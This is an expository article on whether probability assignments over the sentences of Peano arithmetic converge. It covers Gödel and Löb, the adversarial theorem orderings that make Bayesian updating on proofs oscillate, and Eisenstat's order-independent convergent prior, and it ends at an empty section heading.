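# Can a formal theory prove that a process assigning probabilities to its own sentences converges?

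## What does it mean for a theory to prove that beliefs about its own sentences converge?

A formal theory consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. Its theorems are the sentences that have proofs. Proofs are found one at a time, so at any moment most theorems of an interesting theory are still unknown. Some procedures therefore assign each sentence a probability and revise it as new theorems are proved. Such a procedure is a program that runs forever, printing one set of probabilities on day 1, another on day 2, and so on.

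Such a program's probabilities converge if each sentence's probability approaches a fixed value as the program revises it. Whether this happens is an ordinary mathematical question. But theories of arithmetic can describe programs, including one that assigns probabilities to the theory's own sentences. This raises the stranger question of whether the theory itself can prove that those probabilities converge. That question has several versions, and distinguishing them takes some logic.

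### Why logical facts need probabilities

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) contrast two reasons for not knowing what a computer will output. The output may depend on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, in which case no amount of thinking will reveal it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which nobody has worked out yet but someone could by thinking alone.

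Ordinary probability theory can describe uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about a digit of π that one hasn't computed. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1+1=2" implies it. The laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. The sensible answer for someone who has not done the computation, about one in ten, breaks the laws either way. Obeying all of them requires logical omniscience, a difficulty the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950.

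The usual solution is to require the reasoner to obey the laws of probability fully only in the long run. A deductive process is a program that outputs a growing finite list of theorems. Its list on day n, D_n, might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees D_n and outputs probabilities P_n. If P_n(φ) approaches a limit as n grows, that limit is called P∞(φ). The hope is that P∞ is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability and gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. The two main families of procedure are Bayesian ones, which start from a prior and condition on each theorem as it arrives, and logical inductors, which treat the probabilities as market prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

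Convergence alone is easy to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0 until a proof of it appears, and 1 from then on. Each probability changes at most once, so each has a limit. But if the theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence φ, then φ and its negation both keep probability 0 forever, although coherence requires their probabilities to add up to 1.

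### Peano arithmetic and its codes

The theory in question is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, for "the next number", for addition and for multiplication, along with the logical vocabulary, and its variables range over natural numbers and nothing else. Seven axioms fix how these operations behave. An induction scheme then adds infinitely many more, one for every formula A(x):

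A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(x+1)) → ∀x A(x)

Checking whether a given sentence is an instance of the scheme is a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, so PA counts as a formal theory even though it has infinitely many axioms. PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves φ. PA refutes φ when it proves ¬φ. A sentence is independent of PA when PA neither proves nor refutes it, and PA is consistent when there is no sentence that it both proves and refutes.

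Formulas in the language of PA refer only to numbers, so we represent sentences, proofs and programs using Kurt Gödel's method of giving each one a code number. Any coding scheme works if a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ. A program can check whether x codes a PA proof of the sentence with code y, and a formula Prf(x, y) expresses this relation between numbers. The formula Prov(y), short for ∃x Prf(x, y), expresses that the sentence with code y is provable in PA.

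PA ⊢ φ and Prov(⌜φ⌝) are easy to confuse. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that PA ⊢ φ is a claim people make about PA from outside, whereas Prov(⌜φ⌝) is a sentence of arithmetic that PA can use in its own proofs. Much of what follows concerns facts about a process that anyone can see from outside PA, but that PA may or may not be able to prove.

Programs get the same treatment as proofs. PA represents a computable function f if there is a formula γ(x, v) such that, for all numbers n and y,

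f(n) = y if and only if PA ⊢ ∀v(γ(n, v) ↔ v = y)

If PA is consistent, then for every computable function f, it can work out each value of f correctly and prove that the value is unique. Writing down a sentence about f requires only writing out γ, not running the program for f, which may be very slow.

A process that assigns probabilities is a computable function too. It takes a day and the code of a sentence and returns a fraction, which is a pair of whole numbers. So "P_100(φ) < 1/2" abbreviates a sentence of arithmetic, which PA proves if the program's output for φ on day 100 is below 1/2 and refutes otherwise.

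PA can sometimes prove a claim for each value separately but not for all values at once. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. For any particular input, PA can prove this with a proof that follows the program's computation step by step, but it cannot prove the sentence "for every x the output is 0, 1 or 2".

### A sentence about its own probability

Since a formula can mention the code of any sentence, it can mention the code of a sentence that contains the formula itself. The diagonal lemma makes this exact: for every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

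PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

Take A(y) to be "on day 100 the process gives the sentence with code y a probability below 1/2". The construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* then goes like this. Substituting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation, so PA represents it. Let B(x) be the formula "take the formula with code x, put the number x in place of its variable, and the resulting sentence has property A". B(x) has a code of its own, say k. Now put k into B, and call the resulting sentence χ. By the definition of B, χ holds exactly when the sentence obtained by putting k into formula number k has property A. But formula number k is B, and putting k into B gives χ. PA can carry out this computation, and so

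PA ⊢ χ ↔ P_100(χ) < 1/2

The lemma shows that such a sentence is provably equivalent in truth value to the statement that its probability on day 100 is below one half. People often paraphrase the sentence as "my probability on day 100 is below one half", which is helpful but overstates the lemma, because the lemma doesn't show that the two have the same meaning.

The sentence χ still poses a problem for the process. If the program outputs 0.3 for χ on day 100, PA can verify that output and thereby prove χ. If it outputs 0.7, PA refutes χ. Whatever number the program outputs that day is on the wrong side of one half. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a version of this using a market in which a share pays a dollar exactly if its price is below 50 cents. A process must handle sentences of this kind to have sensible beliefs about itself.

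### The limits on what PA proves

Gödel applied the diagonal lemma to unprovability and obtained a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If PA is consistent, it does not prove G. J. Barkley Rosser's refinement of 1936 gives the first incompleteness theorem in its usual form: if PA is consistent, there is a sentence R such that

PA ⊬ R and PA ⊬ ¬R

The second incompleteness theorem exhibits a particular unprovable sentence. Let Con(PA) be ¬Prov(⌜0=1⌝), the arithmetical sentence expressing that PA proves no contradiction. If PA is consistent, then

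PA ⊬ Con(PA)

Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalises this:

if PA ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then PA ⊢ φ

Reasoning outside PA, we naturally accept every implication of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". PA proves such an implication only when it already proves φ, so the implication adds nothing. The second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is 0=1. PA refutes 0=1, so the implication is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether PA proves a sentence that it proves equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem shows that it does. PA can even prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form Prov(⌜Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝).

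None of this is a reason to doubt that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency in 1936 using a stronger form of induction than PA has. The theorem limits what PA can prove, and other theories can prove more.

Con(PA) also shows that a theory can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. Assume that PA is consistent. Then no number codes a proof of 0=1, and a finite computation confirms this for each n, so PA ⊢ ¬Prf(n, ⌜0=1⌝) for every n. But PA does not prove ∀x ¬Prf(x, ⌜0=1⌝), because that sentence is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

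Whether PA proves that a process converges depends on the program text that defines the process, not only on the probabilities it prints. Rosser's modified notion of provability shows why. In it, a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable in either sense, yet PA proves its own consistency when the statement uses Rosser's notion and not when it uses the ordinary one. Two formulas can therefore be true of the same things while PA proves different facts about them. Likewise, two programs can print identical probabilities every day, forever, and PA may prove that one converges without proving it of the other.

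### Convergence as a sentence of arithmetic

PA has no real numbers, and P∞(φ) may well be irrational, so the claim that a limit exists needs a form that speaks only of whole numbers and fractions. The standard one, due to Cauchy, requires the probabilities to come arbitrarily close to one another and stay close:

∀φ ∀k ∃N ∀m ∀n (m > N ∧ n > N → |P_m(φ) − P_n(φ)| < 1/k)

Here φ ranges over codes of sentences and k over positive whole numbers. For every sentence and every tolerance 1/k, there is a day N after which any two of the sentence's probabilities differ by less than 1/k. Conv(φ) denotes everything after the first quantifier, which is the claim that the probabilities of φ converge.

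Conv(φ) has the form "for all, there exists, for all", which makes it harder to check by computation than the sentences of the previous section. If Con(PA) were false, a single counterexample would be enough to refute it, and if a program halts, running it long enough shows that it does. But no finite record of probabilities can settle whether Conv(φ) is true. If the probability of φ stays between 0.50 and 0.51 from day 1,000 to day 1,000,000, it may still jump to 0.9 the next day. That jump would rule out N = 1,000 for a tolerance of one tenth, but not N = 2,000,000.

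PA can still prove some sentences of this shape. One example concerns the crude reasoner, which gives 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards. The following argument is a direct derivation, not a published theorem. If a proof of φ ever appears, let N be the day it appears; otherwise, let N be 1. The probability never changes after day N, so this N works for every k. PA can carry out this reasoning for all φ at once, so it proves the displayed sentence for the crude reasoner. The proof does not give a way to find N. A program that computed a suitable N from φ would decide whether PA proves φ, since one could run the reasoner past day N and check whether the probability is 1, and no program can decide that for every φ.

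### Four claims to keep apart

When someone says that PA can prove that a process converges on its own sentences, they may mean any of these:

1. For each sentence φ, PA ⊢ Conv(φ). There may be a different proof for every φ, and no single proof that covers them all.
2. PA ⊢ ∀φ Conv(φ). One proof covers every sentence.
3. PA proves that P∞ is coherent with PA: that the limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for whatever PA proves and 0 for whatever it refutes.
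4. The process gives its own limit the right expected value. Write E_n for the expected value, by the probabilities of day n, of a quantity that a formula defines. The claim is that E_n(P∞(φ)) and P_n(φ) draw together as n grows, for every φ.

All four differ from the fact that the process converges. A mathematician may prove that fact using assumptions that PA cannot prove. For instance, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the theory is consistent when they prove that logical inductors converge.

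The four questions also have different answers. A single proof for all sentences yields a proof for each, but the converse can fail for sentences of arithmetic, as in the earlier example of Con(PA). Beliefs can converge without being coherent, as the crude reasoner's do.

Trust in the limit is a claim about the numbers the process outputs, not about what PA proves. The two are connected, though, because a formula defines a quantity in Garrabrant and colleagues' sense only if the theory proves that exactly one value satisfies it. Unless PA proves that P∞(φ) exists, it is unclear what its expected value would be.

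In the short research post *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asks whether there is a logical inductor over PA that trusts its limits and for which PA proves, for each φ, that the limit exists. Garrabrant also describes a process whose limits PA can prove exist, but which does not trust them. It is an ordinary logical inductor with an added instruction to set all probabilities to 0 forever if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent. Because PA is consistent, the instruction never runs and the probabilities are the same as the original inductor's, but including it lets PA prove that every limit exists. The process does not trust these limits because its probability for ⊤, a trivially true sentence, tends to 1, while its expectation of P∞(⊤) tends to the probability it gives in the limit to PA's consistency, which is below 1.

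## Why can Bayesian updating on proofs fail to converge?

The most direct way to revise probabilities as theorems arrive is Bayes's rule. Start with a prior P, which assigns a probability to every sentence before any proofs have appeared. When a theorem t arrives, replace the probability of each sentence φ by its conditional probability given t:

P(φ | t) = P(φ ∧ t) / P(t)

Then treat the result as the new prior and wait for the next theorem.

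The prior must be computable and propositionally coherent. Propositional coherence means that the prior obeys the laws of probability wherever a truth table can check them: a tautology gets probability 1, and when a truth table shows that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The prior must also give every theorem a positive probability, because updating on a theorem with probability 0 would mean dividing by zero. Full coherence with PA would be better, but no program can compute a prior that has it.

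Priors like this are easy to build. One way is to treat every sentence that is not a Boolean combination of shorter sentences as an atom, and imagine tossing a fair coin to decide whether each atom is true. The probability of φ is then the fraction of rows of its truth table that make φ true. This prior is crude, since it gives ∀z(z=z) probability 1/2, but it satisfies all the conditions. Better priors would presumably give more sensible conjectures. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) expresses doubt that updating a prior on whatever one proves captures mathematical intuition well, unless one restricts the domain and chooses the prior carefully.

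No choice of prior makes this procedure converge in general. Demski (2016), in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, showed that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push the probability of a sentence back and forth between values near 0 and near 1 forever. This adversary, whom Demski calls a troll, shows the process only true theorems.

### No program can separate theorems from refutable sentences

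The proof depends on the fact that if PA is consistent, its theorems and its refutable sentences are recursively inseparable. This means that no program halts on every sentence, outputs "yes" for every theorem and outputs "no" for every refutable sentence. The program may output anything for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

A separator must halt on every sentence. A program that searches through all proofs until it finds one of φ or one of ¬φ would correctly sort theorems from refutable sentences, but it would run forever on an independent sentence, so it isn't a separator, as a reader's comment on *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* explains. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) finds that a program that always halts can't be right on every theorem and every refutable sentence, even if it may answer "abstain". According to the same paper,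 this obstacle doesn't arise for decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication.

The diagonal lemma gives a short proof for PA. Suppose that a program S halts on every sentence and separates the two sets. The lemma supplies a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ "S answers 'no' on D"

As with the earlier sentence about its own probability on day 100, PA can verify whatever the program outputs. If S outputs "no" on D, then D is a theorem, and if S outputs "yes", D is refutable, so S is wrong about D either way. Logicians call a pair of sets effectively inseparable when, roughly, a program can find such an error for any proposed separator, and *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) gives the theorems and refutable sentences of PA as an example.

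### Halving the odds with a true theorem

Demski credits the following argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant. Let x be a sentence whose current probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and consider a program that answers "yes" on a sentence y if P(y | x) > 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Assume for simplicity that P outputs exact fractions, so that the program always halts. It can't separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so it makes a mistake somewhere. One possibility is that it answers "no" on a theorem y, in which case P(y | x) ≤ 1/2. The other is that it answers "yes" on a refutable sentence c. Then ¬c is a theorem, and P(¬c | x) < 1/2. So in both cases there is a theorem y with

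P(y | x) ≤ 1/2

(If a program can only approximate P, the same argument gives a bound slightly above 1/2, which slows the adversary down a little.)

The adversary now shows the process the sentence x → y. PA proves this sentence because it proves y. To see what the update does, note that x ∧ (x → y) is propositionally equivalent to x ∧ y, while ¬x ∧ (x → y) is equivalent to ¬x. So the update removes the part of x's probability in which y is false and leaves all of ¬x's probability in place:

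new odds of x = P(x ∧ y) / P(¬x) = P(y | x) × (old odds of x)

Since P(y | x) is at most 1/2, the odds of x fall by at least half.

Suppose that P(x) = 0.5 and P(y | x) = 0.4. Then P(x ∧ y) = 0.2 and P(¬x) = 0.5, so P(x → y) = 0.7. Conditioning on x → y lowers the probability of x to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286.

People sometimes reason like this too. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to prove that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this conclusion incredible may lose some confidence in the axiom of choice on learning that it follows. The adversary's version is strange because y is a theorem, so any sentence x implies it. The process doesn't account for this because it has received a proof of x → y but not of y.

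The updated probabilities satisfy the same conditions as the prior, so the adversary can find another theorem and repeat the step. If each step exactly halves the odds of x, ten steps reduce them from 1:1 to 1:1,024, a probability just below 0.001.

With the coin-tossing prior, the adversary doesn't have to search for suitable theorems. Let x be Con(PA), the consistency of arithmetic, which starts at probability 1/2. Every theorem that begins with a quantifier is its own atom, so its probability given x is 1/2 unless it is the atom in Con(PA). Updating on Con(PA) → ∀z(z=z) reduces the probability of Con(PA) to 1/3, and then updating on Con(PA) → ∀z(z+0=z) reduces it to 1/5. After ten trivial implications of this kind, the probability of Con(PA) is below 1/1000.

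To raise the probability of x, the adversary applies the same trick to ¬x. By the program argument, there is a theorem y with P(y | ¬x) ≤ 1/2. The adversary shows the process the sentence ¬x → y, which at least halves the odds of ¬x and so at least doubles the odds of x. Twenty exact doublings raise the odds of x from 1:1,024 to 1,024:1.

### Swinging for ever

An adversary can combine these two moves to keep the probability of an independent sentence x from converging. In round n, the adversary shows the process implications of the form x → y until the probability of x is below 1/n, then implications of the form ¬x → y until it is above 1 − 1/n, and then the nth theorem on some list of all the theorems of PA. The process eventually updates on every theorem, so missing evidence doesn't explain the failure to converge. A longer schedule that does this for each of the first n undecided sentences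 in round n makes the probability of every independent sentence swing in the same way.

The schedule needs a slightly stronger assumption than Demski's post makes for this result. If P(x ∧ y) = 0, then showing x → y lowers the probability of x to 0, and Bayes's rule can never raise it again. Giving no theorem probability 0 doesn't rule this out, because x ∧ y isn't a theorem when x is independent. A non-dogmatic prior, which never gives probability 0 to a sentence that PA doesn't refute, does rule it out, because PA can't refute x ∧ y without refuting x. The coin-tossing prior is non-dogmatic. A dogmatic prior may stop swinging, but it does so by becoming certain about a sentence that PA leaves open.

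Failure to converge is consistent with the familiar result that a Bayesian who receives the answers to a fixed series of questions expects, with probability 1, that their probabilities will converge. That probability is calculated from the prior, so convergence can still fail in outcomes to which the prior gives probability 0. The actual outcome can be one of these here, because every computable, propositionally coherent prior gives the theorems of PA joint probability 0.

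That claim can be proved directly. Let Yₙ be the conjunction of the first n sentences in a list of all theorems. P(Yₙ) never increases as n grows, so it has a limit c. Suppose c > 0, and choose N large enough that P(Y_N) < 2c. For any theorem t, P(t ∧ Y_N) is at least c, because a long enough conjunction from the list implies both t and Y_N. So P(t | Y_N) > 1/2 for every theorem t, and P(s | Y_N) < 1/2 for every refutable sentence s. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing P(s | Y_N) with 1/2, but no program can separate them. Hence c = 0.

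### Updating on "y is provable" instead

Perhaps the mistake is to condition on the theorem itself, when the process has observed that a proof of it exists. We write □φ for Prov(⌜φ⌝), "PA proves φ", and ◊φ for ¬□¬φ, "PA does not refute φ". When a proof of t turns up, one could condition on □t instead of t.

Demski had proposed this earlier, in *naturalistic logical updates*. The idea was that a process should change its probabilities in the same way whether its own search finds a proof of t or it learns that another computer has found one. This requires that learning □t make t certain, so the prior must give probability 1 to □t → t.

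The standard logic of provability, GL (named for Gödel and Löb), doesn't include this principle. GL describes what PA can prove about its own provability. It adds Löb's theorem, written □(□A → A) → □A, as an axiom to a basic logic of □. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, GL can't also have □A → A as an axiom, because the case where A is a contradiction would make the logic inconsistent. In GL, □t is compatible with ¬t, so learning that t is provable need not make t certain. Demski therefore used a stronger logic, GLS, which describes what is true about PA's provability. GLS keeps everything that GL proves and adds □A → A for every A. To avoid the inconsistency, it drops the rule that lets one put □ in front of anything already proved.

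A prior is GLS-coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to every arithmetical sentence that GLS proves. Here the rules of GLS apply only to the Boolean connectives and the provability formula, and any other quantified sentence counts as a single unit, so GLS doesn't prove even that ∀x(x=x) and ∀y(y=y) are equivalent. Because GLS is this weak, a program can decide what it proves. You can build a GLS-coherent prior by drawing sentences at random from a distribution that gives every sentence some chance, and keeping each one that is consistent in GLS with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is eventually kept. A program can compute this to any accuracy, because either φ or ¬φ is certain to be kept eventually.

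*naturalistic logical updates* left open whether the resulting probabilities converge. They need not, because a similar trick works. Let x be a sentence for which P(◊x) is strictly between 0 and 1. If PA proved both x → y and x → ¬y, it would refute x. So given ◊x, the sentences □(x → y) and □(x → ¬y) can't both hold, and their conditional probabilities add up to at most 1. A program that answers "yes" on y when P(□(x → y) | ◊x) > 1/2 must make a mistake, as before, and it follows that some theorem y has

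P(□(x → y) | ◊x) ≤ 1/2

The adversary then shows the process that x → y is provable. If PA refutes x (that is, if ¬◊x), it proves x → y for any y, so the update keeps all of the probability of ¬◊x but at most half that of ◊x. This cuts the odds of ◊x by at least half. Since GLS proves x → ◊x, x is at most as probable as ◊x, so repeating the step drives the probabilities of both towards 0. To push the probability of x up, the adversary does the same with ¬x.

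*All Mathematicians are Trollable* reaches the same conclusion by bounding P(◊y | ◊x), but its proof of that bound uses an implication in the wrong direction. The derivation above is direct and avoids this problem.

Updating on provability protects some sentences from the adversary, who can push the probability of x down only while P(◊x) is strictly between 0 and 1, and up only while P(□x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Once the process is sure that PA neither proves nor refutes x, the adversary can do neither. But some independent sentences remain open to manipulation forever. If P(□x) or P(□¬x) eventually reached 0 for every x, a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking which probability reached 0 first, and no program can separate them.

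### Predicting the adversary

The process updates on information without accounting for where it came from, according to a remark that Demski reports from a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. If someone shows you balls from a ball pit and every one is red, this suggests that most of the balls in the pit are red if they were picked at random, but very little if you know that the person is picking out red ones on purpose. If the process took into account that the adversary was likely to produce evidence against x, it might likewise have less reason to lower x's probability.

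One way to act on this is to build a good sequence predictor into the prior. Each implication x → y multiplies the odds of x by the probability that y had, given x and everything shown so far. If that probability was already close to 1, the update barely changes the odds. The cumulative effect of many such updates depends on how fast the factors approach 1. An adversary limited to the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on could still drive the odds of x toward 0, because their product shrinks to 0. If the factors were instead 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, 24/25 and so on, their product would never fall below 1/2. A predictor that learned the adversary's pattern quickly enough might therefore keep the odds of x above some positive bound.

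In May 2016 Demski showed that it can't. The adversary doesn't need to look for theorems that the process finds surprising, and can simply go through all the theorems of PA in any order, showing x → y₁, x → y₂, x → y₃ and so on. In the direct version, the odds of x after n steps are

(original odds of x) × P(y₁ ∧ … ∧ yₙ | x)

The probabilities conditional on x are computable and propositionally coherent, so by the earlier derivation they give the theorems of PA joint probability 0. The odds of x therefore tend to 0, whatever the prior. This holds even if the adversary uses a simple, predictable list and the process has far more computing power. Demski concluded that one would have to use an uncomputable prior, give up coherence, or accept a predictor that doesn't become certain of consistent patterns.

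A process can still protect itself by proving the theorems first. Once it has conditioned on y, the implication x → y has probability 1, so being shown the implication doesn't change the process's probabilities. This only helps if the process doesn't choose what to prove by predicting what the adversary will show next, because the adversary would then still be steering it.

### Demski's doubts about GLS-coherence

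In June 2016 Demski questioned the reasons for requiring GLS-coherence. The original aim was to plan for the process later having a proof of t. A GLS-coherent prior makes t certain given □t, but it can still give some probability to the process later having what looks like a proof of t while □t is false. To rule this out, one would have to add a special connection between having a proof and □t, and that connection may make GLS unnecessary.

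Demski also decided that the case for Bayesian updating had run together two kinds of endorsement. Under the stricter kind, the probabilities after seeing some evidence must equal the earlier probabilities conditional on that evidence. The weaker kind requires only that the earlier probabilities defer to the later ones. If P_new is the later assignment, then for every possible assignment f and every sentence φ to which f gives probability p,

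P(φ | P_new = f) = p

This kind of deference is enough for the process to approve of plans it will later make using P_new. It implies Bayesian updating when the process already knows exactly how it will respond to each piece of evidence. But a process that is uncertain about mathematics often can't predict the results of its own later computations, and it can then trust its later probabilities even if they don't come from conditioning on a proof. The trolling theorems still hold, but the argument for the kind of updating they apply to is weaker.

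### Does it matter if there is no adversary?

Demski argues that the process could mislead itself with true theorems, even if no adversary is feeding them to it. It has to prove theorems in some order, and Bayes's rule gives the same result whether an adversary chose that order or a search program produced it. A run of implications that all count against x lowers the probability of x even if they came up together by accident.

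The adversary's trick works on any sentence that has not yet been proved or refuted, so it affects more than the independent sentences, which nothing will ever settle. The probability of any other sentence ends at 0 or 1 once a proof or refutation arrives, but it can be far off until then. If x is a theorem whose proof will turn up on day 1,000,000, ten implications on day 10 can leave the process giving x odds of 1 to 1,024 for most of that time, which would badly mislead anyone who relied on its conjectures.

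Still, the theorems show only that bad orders exist, and the ones constructed here are odd. They present x → y but withhold y, although the usual way to prove such an implication is to prove y first. A reader of Demski's post asked what would happen if the prover always followed x → y with ¬x → y. Together, these two sentences are equivalent to y, so updating on both multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x)/P(y | ¬x), which is 1 if x and y are independent under the process's probabilities. With the coin-tossing prior, this would completely undo the attack's effect on the probability of Con(PA).

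An ordinary theorem prover might therefore do much better than the worst case. But an implication can have a short proof when its conclusion has only a very long one, and then even a prover that looks for the shortest proofs first will find the implication long before the conclusion. In 2016, Demski hoped that some prior might converge for a broad class of orders, but nobody had yet shown that convergence was possible for even one order. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that Sam Eisenstat later found a Bayesian prior that converges for every order by conditioning on when each theorem appears as well as on its truth.

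## Is there a Bayesian prior that converges whatever the order of proofs?

Eisenstat's prior, which Demski published in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, converges whatever the order of proofs. The limit doesn't depend on the order either, and it is coherent with PA as long as every theorem of PA is eventually proved. The prior slightly modifies one that Demski had proposed six years earlier.

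### Drawing a theory at random

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) builds a theory from random sentences in the same way as the later GLS-coherent prior. The process draws sentences forever from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability, for example one that favours short sentences. It keeps every draw that doesn't contradict the sentences already kept. The prior probability of φ is the chance that the process ever keeps φ.

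In the 2012 version, a drawn sentence was kept only if it was consistent, in full first-order logic, with the sentences already kept. This gives every logically provable sentence probability 1, but no program can carry out the check. Demski therefore approximated the prior by repeatedly simulating the draws, searching longer for contradictions each time, and counting how often φ came up before ¬φ.

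Eisenstat's version rejects a draw only if it is propositionally inconsistent with the kept sentences. A truth table can check that, so a program can compute the prior to any accuracy. But this prior, like the coin-tossing prior, allows some absurdity, since a random theory may well contain the negation of ∀z(z=z).

### Conditioning on the nth announcement

Eisenstat treated the kept sentences, in the order they come up, as a list of what someone will announce. Let Xₙ be the nth sentence on the list. When the nth theorem tₙ arrives, the process conditions on Xₙ = tₙ.

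After n announcements, the updated probability P_n(φ) is therefore the chance that the original drawing procedure, started with the n announced sentences, eventually keeps φ. The procedure continues to draw sentences from μ and rejects any that are propositionally inconsistent with those it already has.

Call φ undecided if the announcements so far propositionally imply neither φ nor ¬φ. An undecided sentence could be the very next announcement. The chance of that is at least μ(φ), since rejecting other draws can only make φ more likely to be the next sentence kept. The same goes for ¬φ, so while φ is undecided,

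μ(φ) ≤ P_n(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ)

In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Hahn had already listed the lower bound among the properties a good prior should have, with μ(φ) shrinking exponentially in the length of φ, and observed that Demski's prior has it. That observation concerns the prior before any evidence comes in. With Eisenstat's way of updating, the bound also holds after every announcement.

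Suppose that μ(φ) = 0.01 and μ(¬φ) = 0.02. Then the probability of φ stays between 0.01 and 0.98, or odds of 1:99 and 49:1, until something decides φ. In the earlier attack, ten implications took a sentence from even odds to 1:1,024. Here, an adversary who starts from even odds could cut them exactly in half at most six times, because a seventh halving would give 1:128, which is below the lower limit of 1:99.

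A simplified calculation, which is not in Demski's post, shows why the implications lose their force. Ignore every sentence except φ, ten theorems y₁, …, y₁₀ and the negations of these eleven sentences. At first only φ and ¬φ bear on φ, so its probability is the chance that φ comes up before ¬φ, which is 0.01/0.03, or one third. Now the adversary announces φ → y₁, φ → y₂ and so on up to φ → y₁₀. From then on, drawing any of the ¬yᵢ would also refute φ. If μ gives the ten negations a total probability of 0.07, the chance that φ comes up before all of its rivals is

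0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.07) = 0.1

So the probability of φ is still at least 0.1. It is higher than that, because yᵢ may come up first and eliminate ¬yᵢ as a rival. A longer list of implications would add more rivals, but their probabilities under μ cannot add up to more than 1. If the adversary later announces the theorems y₁, …, y₁₀ themselves, the probability of φ returns to one third.

### Where the trolling argument fails

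Eisenstat's prior meets every condition that the trolling theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* places on a prior. But the trolling theorem also assumes that each update conditions only on the announced theorem, and Eisenstat's construction drops this assumption. If a process used Eisenstat's prior but conditioned only on "t is somewhere on the list", an adversary could still push its probabilities up and down forever.

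It remains true that, for any undecided x, some theorem y has P(y | x) ≤ 1/2. What changes is how much the sentence x → y counts against x. By Bayes's rule, when x → y arrives as announcement n,

new odds of x = (old odds of x) × P(Xₙ = "x → y" | x) / P(Xₙ = "x → y" | ¬x)

where all the probabilities take the earlier announcements into account. Under the old kind of update, the factor was P(y | x) divided by 1, because x → y is certain to be true if x is false. But it isn't certain to be the nth announcement if x is false. Any particular sentence is an unlikely next announcement whether x is true or not, so the adversary can no longer count on the factor of one half.

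Eisenstat's prior isn't designed to predict the adversary, unlike the priors considered in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016). Even after a thousand announcements of the form x → y, it models the next announcement as a fresh draw from μ, so the probability that x is announced next is still at least μ(x).

### Why the probabilities converge

Bounds alone don't guarantee convergence, since a probability could oscillate between 0.01 and 0.98 forever. The following proof uses a reader's version of one step, from a comment on Demski's post, which is more careful than the version in the post.

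Fix a sentence ψ, a small tolerance ε and any infinite, propositionally consistent list of announcements. The first step is to choose a finite set Φ of sentences that contains ψ and has nearly all of μ's probability:

μ(Φ) > 1 − μ(ψ) · ε/2

Such a set exists because the probabilities μ gives to all sentences add up to 1. A draw from μ falls outside Φ with probability less than μ(ψ) · ε/2, so it is much more likely to be ψ than to be anything outside Φ. If we keep drawing, the probability that ψ comes up before any sentence outside Φ is therefore more than

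μ(ψ) / (μ(ψ) + μ(ψ) · ε/2) = 1 / (1 + ε/2) > 1 − ε/2

If μ(ψ) = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, for instance, Φ must have more than 0.9995 of the total probability, and ψ then comes up first more than 95% of the time. The announcements don't affect this, because it concerns the draws before any rejection. If ψ comes up and the process rejects it, ¬ψ already follows from the kept sentences, so ψ is still settled.

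If Φ contains k sentences, there are at most 2ᵏ ways to assign true or false to them. An announcement can rule out some of these assignments, and any assignment ruled out stays ruled out, so there is a day N after which the announcements rule out no more.

Now compare two days m and n after N, and imagine running the drawing procedure from each of them using the same draws. As long as the draws stay inside Φ, whether the procedure keeps a sentence depends only on which assignments remain, and these are the same on both days. So the two runs keep and reject the same sentences. They can disagree about ψ only if a sentence outside Φ comes up before ψ, which has probability less than ε/2. Hence

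|P_m(ψ) − P_n(ψ)| < ε/2

This holds for every ε, with a suitable N for each, so the probabilities of ψ converge.

Demski's original proof restricts Φ to sentences that the announcements never decide, so it needs a separate argument that the sentences outside Φ become unlikely to matter as the announcements decide more of them. The reader's choice of Φ makes that argument unnecessary by including decided sentences. Including them doesn't affect the proof because each has the same truth value in every remaining assignment.

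### Why the order doesn't matter

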